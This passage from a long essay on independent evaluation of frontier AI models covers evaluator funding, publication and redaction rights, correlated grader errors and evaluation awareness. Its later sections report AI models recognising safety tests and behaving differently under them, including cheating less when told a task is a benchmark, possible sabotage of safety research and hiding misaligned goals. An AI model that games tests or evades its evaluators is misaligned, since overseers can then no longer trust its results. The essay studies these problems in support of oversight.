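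Direct payment is also quick to arrange. Anthropic announced the Accenture contract six days after its chief executive proposed embedded evaluators, although talks may have begun earlier. Koivula and Tlaie published their plan in July 2025, but 14 months later Anthropic still had no pool to pay into. Agreeing on contributions, choosing a board and setting rules for evaluators could take a year or more, during which developers would release several new models. Signing a contract now and setting up a pool later seems better than having no evaluation in the meantime, as long as developers don't use the contract as a reason to delay the pool.

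Supporters can also appeal to the principle that polluters should pay. Developers create the risk and collect the profits, so it seems unfair to charge taxpayers or charities for checking the models. This is a good argument for charging developers, but a levy would do that as well as a contract. The principle doesn't determine who should choose the evaluator, sign the contract and decide whether to renew it. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends to legislators that companies fund evaluations without choosing the evaluator or otherwise influencing the result.

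Some lawmakers have instead made the developer the auditor's client. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. This will probably produce audits sooner than a new levy would, but it also gives developers and audit firms an interest in keeping the arrangement. A later law that moved the money into a pool would have to overcome resistance from both.

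### Which shared errors a pool removes

A pool removes the developer's direct control over the evaluator's income, but an evaluator that needs the developer's approval to get its next job still has a reason to please it. Koivula and Tlaie avoid this problem by having the fund select evaluators as well as pay them.

Gifts in kind also need attention, such as the free model access that METR used in the Hugging Face investigation. For released models, a pool could buy this access at the ordinary price. Unreleased models have no ordinary price, and developers decide who may use them and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. Developers can still shut out a well-funded evaluator, and Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators' dependence on future access as a source of implicit pressure across the field.

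A common pool leaves the five shared inputs and the developer's control of publication in place. Suppose, in the illustrative model, that payment adds pressure in 30% of cases. If all five shared inputs are present, removing that pressure raises the likelihood ratio of two clear reports only from 3.2 to 3.3. If none is present, removing it raises the ratio from 5.5 to 9. A pool therefore strengthens the evidence much more when evaluators already have their own tests, good access and different methods.

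But a pool also means that evaluators share a payer, and perhaps a list of approved methods. Until there is enough money for several pools, a small one could pay for surprise repeats of assessments that developers have commissioned. Evaluators would know that someone with a different payer might test the same version of the model and publish a different result. The engineers in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the auditors' readings, so the pool would not have to match what developers spend.

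## Freedom to publish

Paying for a surprise repeat of an assessment achieves little if the developer can stop the second evaluator from reporting a different result. Developers usually want some say over what evaluators publish, and small differences in contract wording can determine whether readers learn of an adverse finding.

### Four degrees of control

The strictest terms let the developer approve or reject the whole report. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 give it this power. One excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator could not tell readers how much control it had given away. Under another, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, several newer models will probably have replaced the one tested.

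A right of redaction is milder because the evaluator still publishes its conclusion, but how much evidence remains depends on what the developer may remove. A developer that may cut only customer data and working attack instructions can't hide much about its own safety practices, while one that may cut any non-public information can remove nearly everything an embedded evaluator has learned.

A developer with only a right to comment reads the draft and points out mistakes, but the evaluator decides what to change. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a mixture of comment and redaction. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Time for repairs makes sense when a report describes a security hole. But a developer might train the model on the evaluator's examples,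 and the model would then pass those examples but might still have the fault. The evaluator should therefore retest with new examples before reporting that the developer has fixed the problem.

Evaluators with full editorial freedom are mostly those who test released models without the developer's help.

| Developer's right | Can it block an adverse conclusion? | Can readers check the evidence? |
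|---|---|---|
| Approve the whole report | Yes | Only what the developer lets through |
| Redact any non-public information | Usually not | Seldom |
| Redact listed kinds of secret | No | Mostly |
| Comment before publication | No, but it can cause delay | Yes |
| None | No | Yes |

### How silence misleads

Suppose three evaluators with the error rates of the worked example test a model independently, and the developer allows them to publish only if they find the capability absent. If one report appears, a reader who knows of no other assessment will take it as evidence of 3 to 1 that the capability is absent. But suppose the other two evaluators found the capability and the developer blocked their reports. Each blocked report favours presence by 7 to 1, so the three results together favour presence by 49 to 3, or about 16 to 1. From an even prior, learning of the blocked reports and their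 findings should lower the reader's confidence that the capability is absent from 75% to about 6%.

In the earlier case of selective publication, the unpublished reports might have agreed with the published one. Here, every report that finds no problems is published, so a missing report must be adverse.

A public register of assessments could partly substitute for a right to publish by giving readers much of this information. Before starting work, each evaluator would file an entry with its name, the version of the model, the danger being tested and the expected date of the report. The register would not include findings, so it would reveal few trade secrets. If the existence of an unreleased model was secret, the register's operator could withhold the entry until the model's release.

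A missing report doesn't prove that the result was adverse, because the evaluator may have run out of money or abandoned a test that didn't work. Let b be the probability that a clear report goes missing for such a reason, and assume that adverse reports never appear. The probability of a missing report is then 0.1 + 0.9b if the capability is absent and 0.7 + 0.3b if it is present.

| Clear reports lost for innocent reasons | Each missing report favours presence by | One clear report and two missing ones favour | Probability of absence, from an even prior |
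|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 to 1 | Presence, 16 to 1 | 6% |
| 10% | 3.8 to 1 | Presence, 4.9 to 1 | 17% |
| 20% | 2.7 to 1 | Presence, 2.5 to 1 | 29% |
| 50% | 1.5 to 1 | Absence, 1.3 to 1 | 56% |

Even a small chance that a report is missing for an innocent reason weakens the inference considerably. Once b exceeds about 42%, the single clear report outweighs the two missing ones. The register would be more useful if evaluators had to record why a report was missing and the developer could not dictate the reason.

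Milgrom's general argument in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) implies that a register would also make reports less likely to go unpublished for innocent reasons. If readers treat a missing report as bad news, a developer with a favorable report has a strong reason to get it published, and the reports still missing then look worse. The argument fails if readers don't know that an assessment took place, but a register would provide that information.

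Transluce is not allowed to publish any results, good or bad, about OpenAI's internal-only models. Readers lose the findings, but they have no reason to infer anything from their absence.

### Drug trials that never appeared

Medicine has measured this problem unusually well, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds results that journals never published. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the agency's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them.

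| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Journal article agreed with the FDA | Journal article presented the result as positive anyway | No journal article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen positive results in 94% of trials, while the FDA counted 51%. The published effects were also about a third larger than those in the FDA's files. The drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled all the FDA's data, so publication bias had exaggerated a real effect.

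By these figures, a negative or questionable trial was about 23 times as likely to go unpublished as a positive one. For anyone who knew that a trial had taken place, non-publication was therefore strong evidence of a negative or questionable result. But a simple list of trials would not have exposed the 11 that were published in misleading articles. To catch these, a register must also record the main measure and the result that would count as a failure before the test begins.

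Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had withheld papers or journals had rejected them. Contracts did allow companies to withhold papers. For *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (2006), Gøtzsche and colleagues read the protocols of 44 Danish trials from the mid-1990s and found that 40 restricted the investigators' right to publish. In 22 of the trials, the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these restrictions.

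Researchers with more bargaining power can refuse such terms. *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (Mello, Clarridge and Studdert, 2005) reports a survey of administrators at 107 American medical schools. More than 85% said they would reject a clause that let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish it. But a medical school also has patients, students and other sponsors, while a small AI evaluator may have only a handful of developers to work with.

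Leading medical journals began to require trials to be registered in advance in 2005, and American law extended the requirement in 2007. Reporting seems to have improved. In 2022, Turner and colleagues found that journals had transparently reported 7 of 15 negative trials of newer antidepressants, compared with 3 of 36 in their original study. The other 8 were missing or misreported.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. Afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed too, including the standard care that a new treatment had to improve on, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

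No one could repeat Turner's study for AI, because no regulator has a complete file of assessments to compare with the published ones. Nobody knows how many adverse reports on frontier models, if any, have gone unpublished.

### What developers promised and what they sought

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic on 12 September 2026 to embedded evaluators who would verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would also have the right to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Days later OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence".

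Amodei compared the plan to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. This is a good precedent for access but a poor one for publication, because American bank supervisors report to their agency and generally keep their findings confidential.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted more control than these promises suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings might reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff might carry information to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to observe the evaluators at work, and another would have barred evaluators from working at two developers at once.

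Either measure could weaken an assessment. An observer would learn the evaluators' questions, and employees might speak less freely with a colleague in the room. An evaluator tied to one developer would depend on it more and could not compare it with other companies. METR later agreed to work inside both companies, so any ban presumably applies to individual staff.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It said it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details,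 not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

These replies confirm part of what the anonymous sources said. Anthropic's exception is worrying because it covers the evaluators least able to resist pressure. A new firm may well make mistakes about an unfamiliar model, but a right to comment would let Anthropic correct them without letting it block the report. OpenAI's answer improves on its 2025 contract excerpts, if its new agreements follow it. NPR reported in November that assessors in OpenAI's pilot could publish once the company had redacted confidential information.

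### Standards written by evaluators

Evaluators have tried to agree on terms that a small organisation would struggle to win alone. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control. The signatories signed in a personal capacity and included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The letter allows redaction through a time-limited process, but only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.

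That list is narrower than "any non-public information", though intellectual property could still cover much of how a developer trains its models. The letter also calls for direct communication with company boards, protection against retaliatory lawsuits and limits on non-disclosure agreements. Evaluators should be confident that their funding will continue even if their findings are unflattering. Another condition is that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer, which would be hard to reconcile with the Accenture contract announced the same day.

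The AI Evaluator Forum asks each developer to embed several evaluators and let them report where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff. If evaluators are free to publish disagreements, their agreement is more informative, because readers would have heard if they had disagreed.

The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard for the minimum conditions of independent evaluations, as an example of terms that others could enforce. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, so readers of its report should learn about any restrictions, unlike readers of the Danish trials.

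Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership but does not expressly forbid a competitor's control, and evaluators' donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators. This is the most serious gap for publication, because even an evaluator with complete editorial control may soften its own report to be invited back, and no redaction notice would reveal the change.

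Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the resulting evaluations "clearly captured". METR, which the Forum names as an early adopter, has published several findings that developers can't have welcomed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the best example so far of what a right of redaction allows. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Apollo Research, which has a comparable right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI, calls this "meta-transparency".

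Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, including an unwelcome one that Anthropic could have blocked if it had held a right of approval. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on an ambiguous question. Another evaluator who could see the evidence might interpret it differently, or notice an assumption that METR had absorbed from Anthropic. Cotra argues more broadly that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on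 opaque judgement.

METR's access also helped readers judge Anthropic's wording. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

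The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it sounded more reassuring than the evidence behind it. A reviewer bound to secrecy could have noticed the difference but would not have been able to tell anyone.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that when Anthropic embedded METR's team in October, it kept the right to make METR redact certain sensitive findings. So Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control seems to mean that evaluators choose their conclusions, but Anthropic can still decide how much supporting evidence the public sees.

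### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators can publish only what they know, and they learn a good deal of it from the developer's staff. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to NPR, Korbak had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" as its reason for firing the three researchers. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner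 of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job.

Outsiders have little basis for choosing between these accounts, and both could be partly true. A researcher might break a rule on sensitive information while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

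The terms of the pilot could add to this caution. NPR reported that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee with an embarrassing fact to share may still not want the company told first.

California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities or to certain people within the company. The law does not cover reports to outside evaluators. Adding accredited evaluators would give employees a lawful way to correct an incomplete set of records, provided the evaluators kept legitimate secrets confidential.

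### Protection for uninvited testers

People who test a released model without the developer's help don't need its approval to publish, but the developer could still suspend their accounts or threaten to sue. Terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which safety testers may need to make. Experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for legal protection for such evaluators, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

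In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) propose that developers promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing their findings, and not to close their accounts because of the research. The paper recommends both promises because a suspended account ends the test at once, even if a lawsuit is unlikely.

Computer security offers a partial precedent. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. Companies can still bring civil claims, so a promise from each developer not to sue, or a new statute, would protect AI testers better.

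A safe harbour needs limits, or anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be testing it. Its terms could require testers to avoid other people's data, stop once they have demonstrated a fault, and report dangerous faults privately before publishing them. Even with those limits, the protection is valuable for independent confirmation, because the developer has not chosen or paid these testers or edited their findings. It doesn't give them access to unreleased models, though, or let them switch off safeguards.

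### What should stay secret, and for how long

Some findings should not appear in full. If evaluators find that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, their report might have to omit the instructions the model gave, which are the most convincing evidence. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

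Commercial secrecy is the harder case. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers consider crucial intellectual property. METR's assessment of Anthropic is an extreme example, because the best evidence of how AI speeds up research might also show rivals how to speed up theirs. Publication could therefore increase the danger, but Anthropic would also lose its lead, and outsiders can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction.

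Time limits on redactions would ease the conflict. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws, usually gives a company 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Some AI secrets need protection for longer than others. A jailbreak may be harmless once the developer has blocked it, and a training method may be widely known within a year, but instructions for making a pathogen may never be safe to release. Each redaction could therefore have an expiry date based on the type of information, with permanent secrecy only for information that stays dangerous.

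In its letter, the Forum asks for a time-limited redaction process. This would stop a developer from delaying a report indefinitely, but it wouldn't necessarily make the developer restore the redacted passages later. To address both problems, a contract could set a deadline for requesting redactions and a date when the redactions expire.

Evaluators can also give the unredacted report to someone who can keep it secret. Transluce, for example, will give its full findings to an OpenAI Foundation committee. That committee is also the final level of appeal for disputes over redactions, after OpenAI's contact person and executives. It may be conscientious, but it is part of the organisation under assessment, so a government regulator, or a referee whom neither side can dismiss, would be a better judge of whether a passage contains a secret.

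Confidential disclosure of the negative antidepressant trials let the FDA take them into account when it approved drugs, but doctors who relied on journals chose treatments without knowing about them. Likewise, a regulator with the full report can order a developer to fix a model while customers and other evaluators go on believing that every assessment was favourable. The regulator should at least publish whether the redacted evidence supports the evaluator's public conclusion.

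### Errors that publication leaves in place

A right to publish removes the developer's control over which results readers see, unless the developer can regain it through broad redactions. It also makes evaluator shopping riskier, since an evaluator dropped after raising concerns could still publish them. But the developer can still choose a lenient evaluator at the start, and payment and the hope of future access still pressure the evaluator while it writes.

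Freedom to publish also leaves the five shared inputs in place, and how much it helps depends on them. Suppose a developer reports that a capability is absent, hires three evaluators and publishes one clear report if it gets any. If the evaluators share none of the five inputs with the developer, the two clear reports that readers see have a ratio of 4.6. With a single evaluator who publishes whatever it finds, the ratio would be 9. If all five inputs are shared, as in the illustrative model, the ratio rises only from 3.0 to 3.3, because evaluators who mostly repeat the developer's result seldom have an adverse finding for the developer to hide.

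Openness can make those inputs easier to detect. By describing the incomplete transcripts, METR showed readers how far its investigation of the Hugging Face attack had relied on OpenAI's records and where to be careful. Publishing methods lets other evaluators find a bad prompt or a lax scoring rule, but it also makes it easier to copy one.

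## What the designs leave: shared methods, shared staff and models that recognise tests

An evaluator could have legal access, secret test items, an assigned client, pooled funding and full freedom to publish, and still repeat the developer's mistakes. It may run the same software or employ people who learned the work at the developer. The model may also behave differently whenever anyone tests it. Laws and contracts have the least effect on these sources of shared error.

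### Shared software and related graders

AISI already published its testing software, Inspect, and in June 2026 it announced that it was also making public parts of the research tools behind its evaluations. This helps small evaluators, and many users find faults faster than one team would. But an unnoticed fault in a shared tool, such as cutting off long answers, would lower a model's score at every organisation that uses the tool.

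AISI also uses developers' tools and models in its tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The tests are built on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one language model plays the users and simulates the results of the tested model's actions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had done best in early trials, filled that role. Three of the four models tested were also Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5.

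AISI found no sabotage. It had rebuilt much of Petri to make the scenarios more realistic, so its tests differed substantially from Anthropic's own. But a Claude model ran the scenarios, and if Claude models share a blind spot, that model may not have created the situations in which the others would misbehave.

A language model also graded the transcripts for sabotage. AISI staff reviewed some of the transcripts it flagged and found only false alarms. This kind of review can catch false alarms, but not sabotage the grader missed. If the developer uses a similar grader, both assessments may miss the same sabotage.

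### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did accurate models from different companies.

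The researchers then used some of the models as graders without an answer key. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrated models stronger than itself because it could not recognise correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. An evaluator that grades a new frontier model with an older one may therefore underestimate what the new model can do, which in a dangerous-capability test would make the model look safer than it is.

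Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often two models made the same mistakes than their accuracy would predict. Across 9 graders and 39 graded models, graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

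Two newer studies have measured what this does to panels of graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and checked their answers against the majority view of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. Both papers use the formula given earlier for the effective number of assessments.

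| Panel | Graders | Average error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open-weight models, with two prompts each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues: those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
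| Hossain and colleagues: the six frontier models and the five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier graders came from rival companies, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have, so using graders from different companies helped little. Adding small open-weight models doubled the effective number of independent graders, but the panel of three frontier models was still the most accurate. The small models' independence comes partly from their inaccuracy, so it is less useful than the effective number suggests.

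Kohli's panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent graders of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Established ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers.

If the developer's and the evaluator's errors were as closely correlated as those of the three frontier graders, two clear reports in the worked example would have a likelihood ratio of 4.1 instead of 9. That correlation is probably too high for most assessments. The graders in these studies read identical texts, whereas a developer and an evaluator usually grade different transcripts, and grading is only one source of error. But different transcripts won't help if both graders fail to recognise a whole type of misconduct.

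### Evaluators from the same small world

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

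Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many in the movement regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

The two criticisms suggest opposite errors. Someone with friends or a spouse at a developer may be too lenient, while someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may be too quick to raise an alarm. A reader who thinks METR is too gloomy should check its alarms carefully but has no reason to discount its reassurances. The same applies to assessments by a rival company eager to find faults.

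Evaluators can also share a developer's concerns without sharing its errors. Many of Anthropic's safety staff have the same worries as METR's, but METR still found one of the company's arguments inadequate. A close community is more likely to share a list of dangers. If evaluators, their donors and the developers' safety teams all concentrate on biological weapons and scheming, they may all fail to test for some other harm.

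AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Few people outside the large developers have ever trained a frontier model, so a ban on former staff would leave many of those roles empty. As the worked example showed, an evaluator that misses most of a model's capabilities adds little evidence, even if it is independent.

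Chiodo also worries that evaluators who get a badge, a desk and invitations to Friday drinks may find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the embedded arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating staff would limit these friendships, but the evaluators would know less about the company.

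Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, in addition to the cooling-off periods described earlier. A waiting period before a developer's former employees can assess that developer gives their loyalties time to fade, but a year away won't change how they learned to prompt a model. A waiting period before evaluators can work for a developer reduces the temptation to go easy on a future employer. It also makes evaluation jobs less attractive in a field where developers can pay more, so evaluators might need to be paid during the wait.

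Equity is a simpler problem. People who leave a developer may keep shares worth far more than an evaluator's salary. Anthropic asks its embedded evaluators to hold no equity in the company, but shares in a rival can also create a conflict of interest. An evaluator who owned shares in OpenAI might gain from a harsh report on Anthropic, or lose from one that led to stricter laws for the whole industry. Shares in private companies can be hard to sell, so a strict ban could exclude some of the most capable people. Evaluators could instead disclose their shares and stay out of assessments that might affect what those shares are worth.

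An evaluator could follow all of these rules and still have the same ideas as the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia where one organisation lacks the necessary expertise, and bringing in other organisations could also make a team's errors less like the developer's. For example, former developer staff, who know how to get the most out of a model, could work with biologists or security testers who have never worked at an AI company.

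### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises tests can mislead evaluators who have no people, money or software in common. Such models may also be getting harder to catch. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight was likely to change. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported, from pre-release tests of models, that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that some of the properties that oversight depends on were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

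Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly matching American models, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models from seven families, treats the two as separate questions and warns that safety claims can mislead if they don't specify which one they measure. The evidence on behaviour is mixed:

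- *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers introduced such reasoning.
- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.
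- In a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, told models that a task belonged to a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's went only from 57% to 53%.

Test recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's agent safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. Two assessors who both use confusing scenarios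 could therefore raise the same false alarm.

Models also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models were more cautious, and reasoned longer and more critically, when they believed they were talking to employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but a model may respond in much the same way to a developer's tester and an outside evaluator, and both may see somewhat different behaviour from what an ordinary customer sees.

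To see how much damage this could do in the worked example, suppose that a certain share of the models with a dangerous tendency recognise every test and behave well in it. Each evaluator misses the tendency in the other dangerous models 30% of the time, independently of the other evaluators, and raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless models.

| Independent evaluators, all reporting clear | Likelihood ratio if no dangerous model hides the tendency | If 5% do | If 20% do |
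|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 27 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 243 | 11 | 2.9 |

If 20% of dangerous models hide the tendency, five reports that clear a model are weaker evidence of safety than three. Five evaluators who each sometimes raise a false alarm would all clear a harmless model only 59% of the time, so perfect agreement starts to suggest that the model has hidden the tendency from all of them. Nobody knows the true share, and it could be close to zero for current models. But when METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, its main concern about the alignment assessment was that the model might recognise tests, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. METR rated itself "Uncertain" about the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals.

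### More realistic tests and real conversations

One response is to make tests more like ordinary use, as AISI did in its sabotage study by imitating the coding tools that Anthropic's customers use. On ordinary programming tasks, the models could hardly tell AISI's simulations from records of real work, and the best model was right 62% of the time. But they could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests. In those scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it was allowed to reason, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Realistic software can't fully solve this problem, because some dangerous situations seldom arise outside a test. AISI acknowledged that it might not catch a model that sabotages research only in rare circumstances.

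Another response is to build tests from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. They graded the replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. In the simulated conversations, the new models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as they did in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

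When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, this method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. But it predicted only 1.7 cases of a form of cheating called "calculator hacking" per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2.

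GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, graded both the simulated replies and the real ones. If it missed some type of misbehaviour in both, the prediction would match the outcome, but both would be wrong. An outside evaluator could reduce this risk by having people or an unrelated model grade part of the material.

Evaluators may not need the developer's records to use this method, though they would still need the unreleased model. Williams and colleagues got weaker but still informative predictions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Rare harms are a more serious limit, because a disastrous reply that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear among 1.3 million. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real use doesn't reveal new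 problems before they happen. Both seem right, so evaluators need to test invented scenarios for rare dangers as well as sampling real conversations for common ones.

### Looking inside the model

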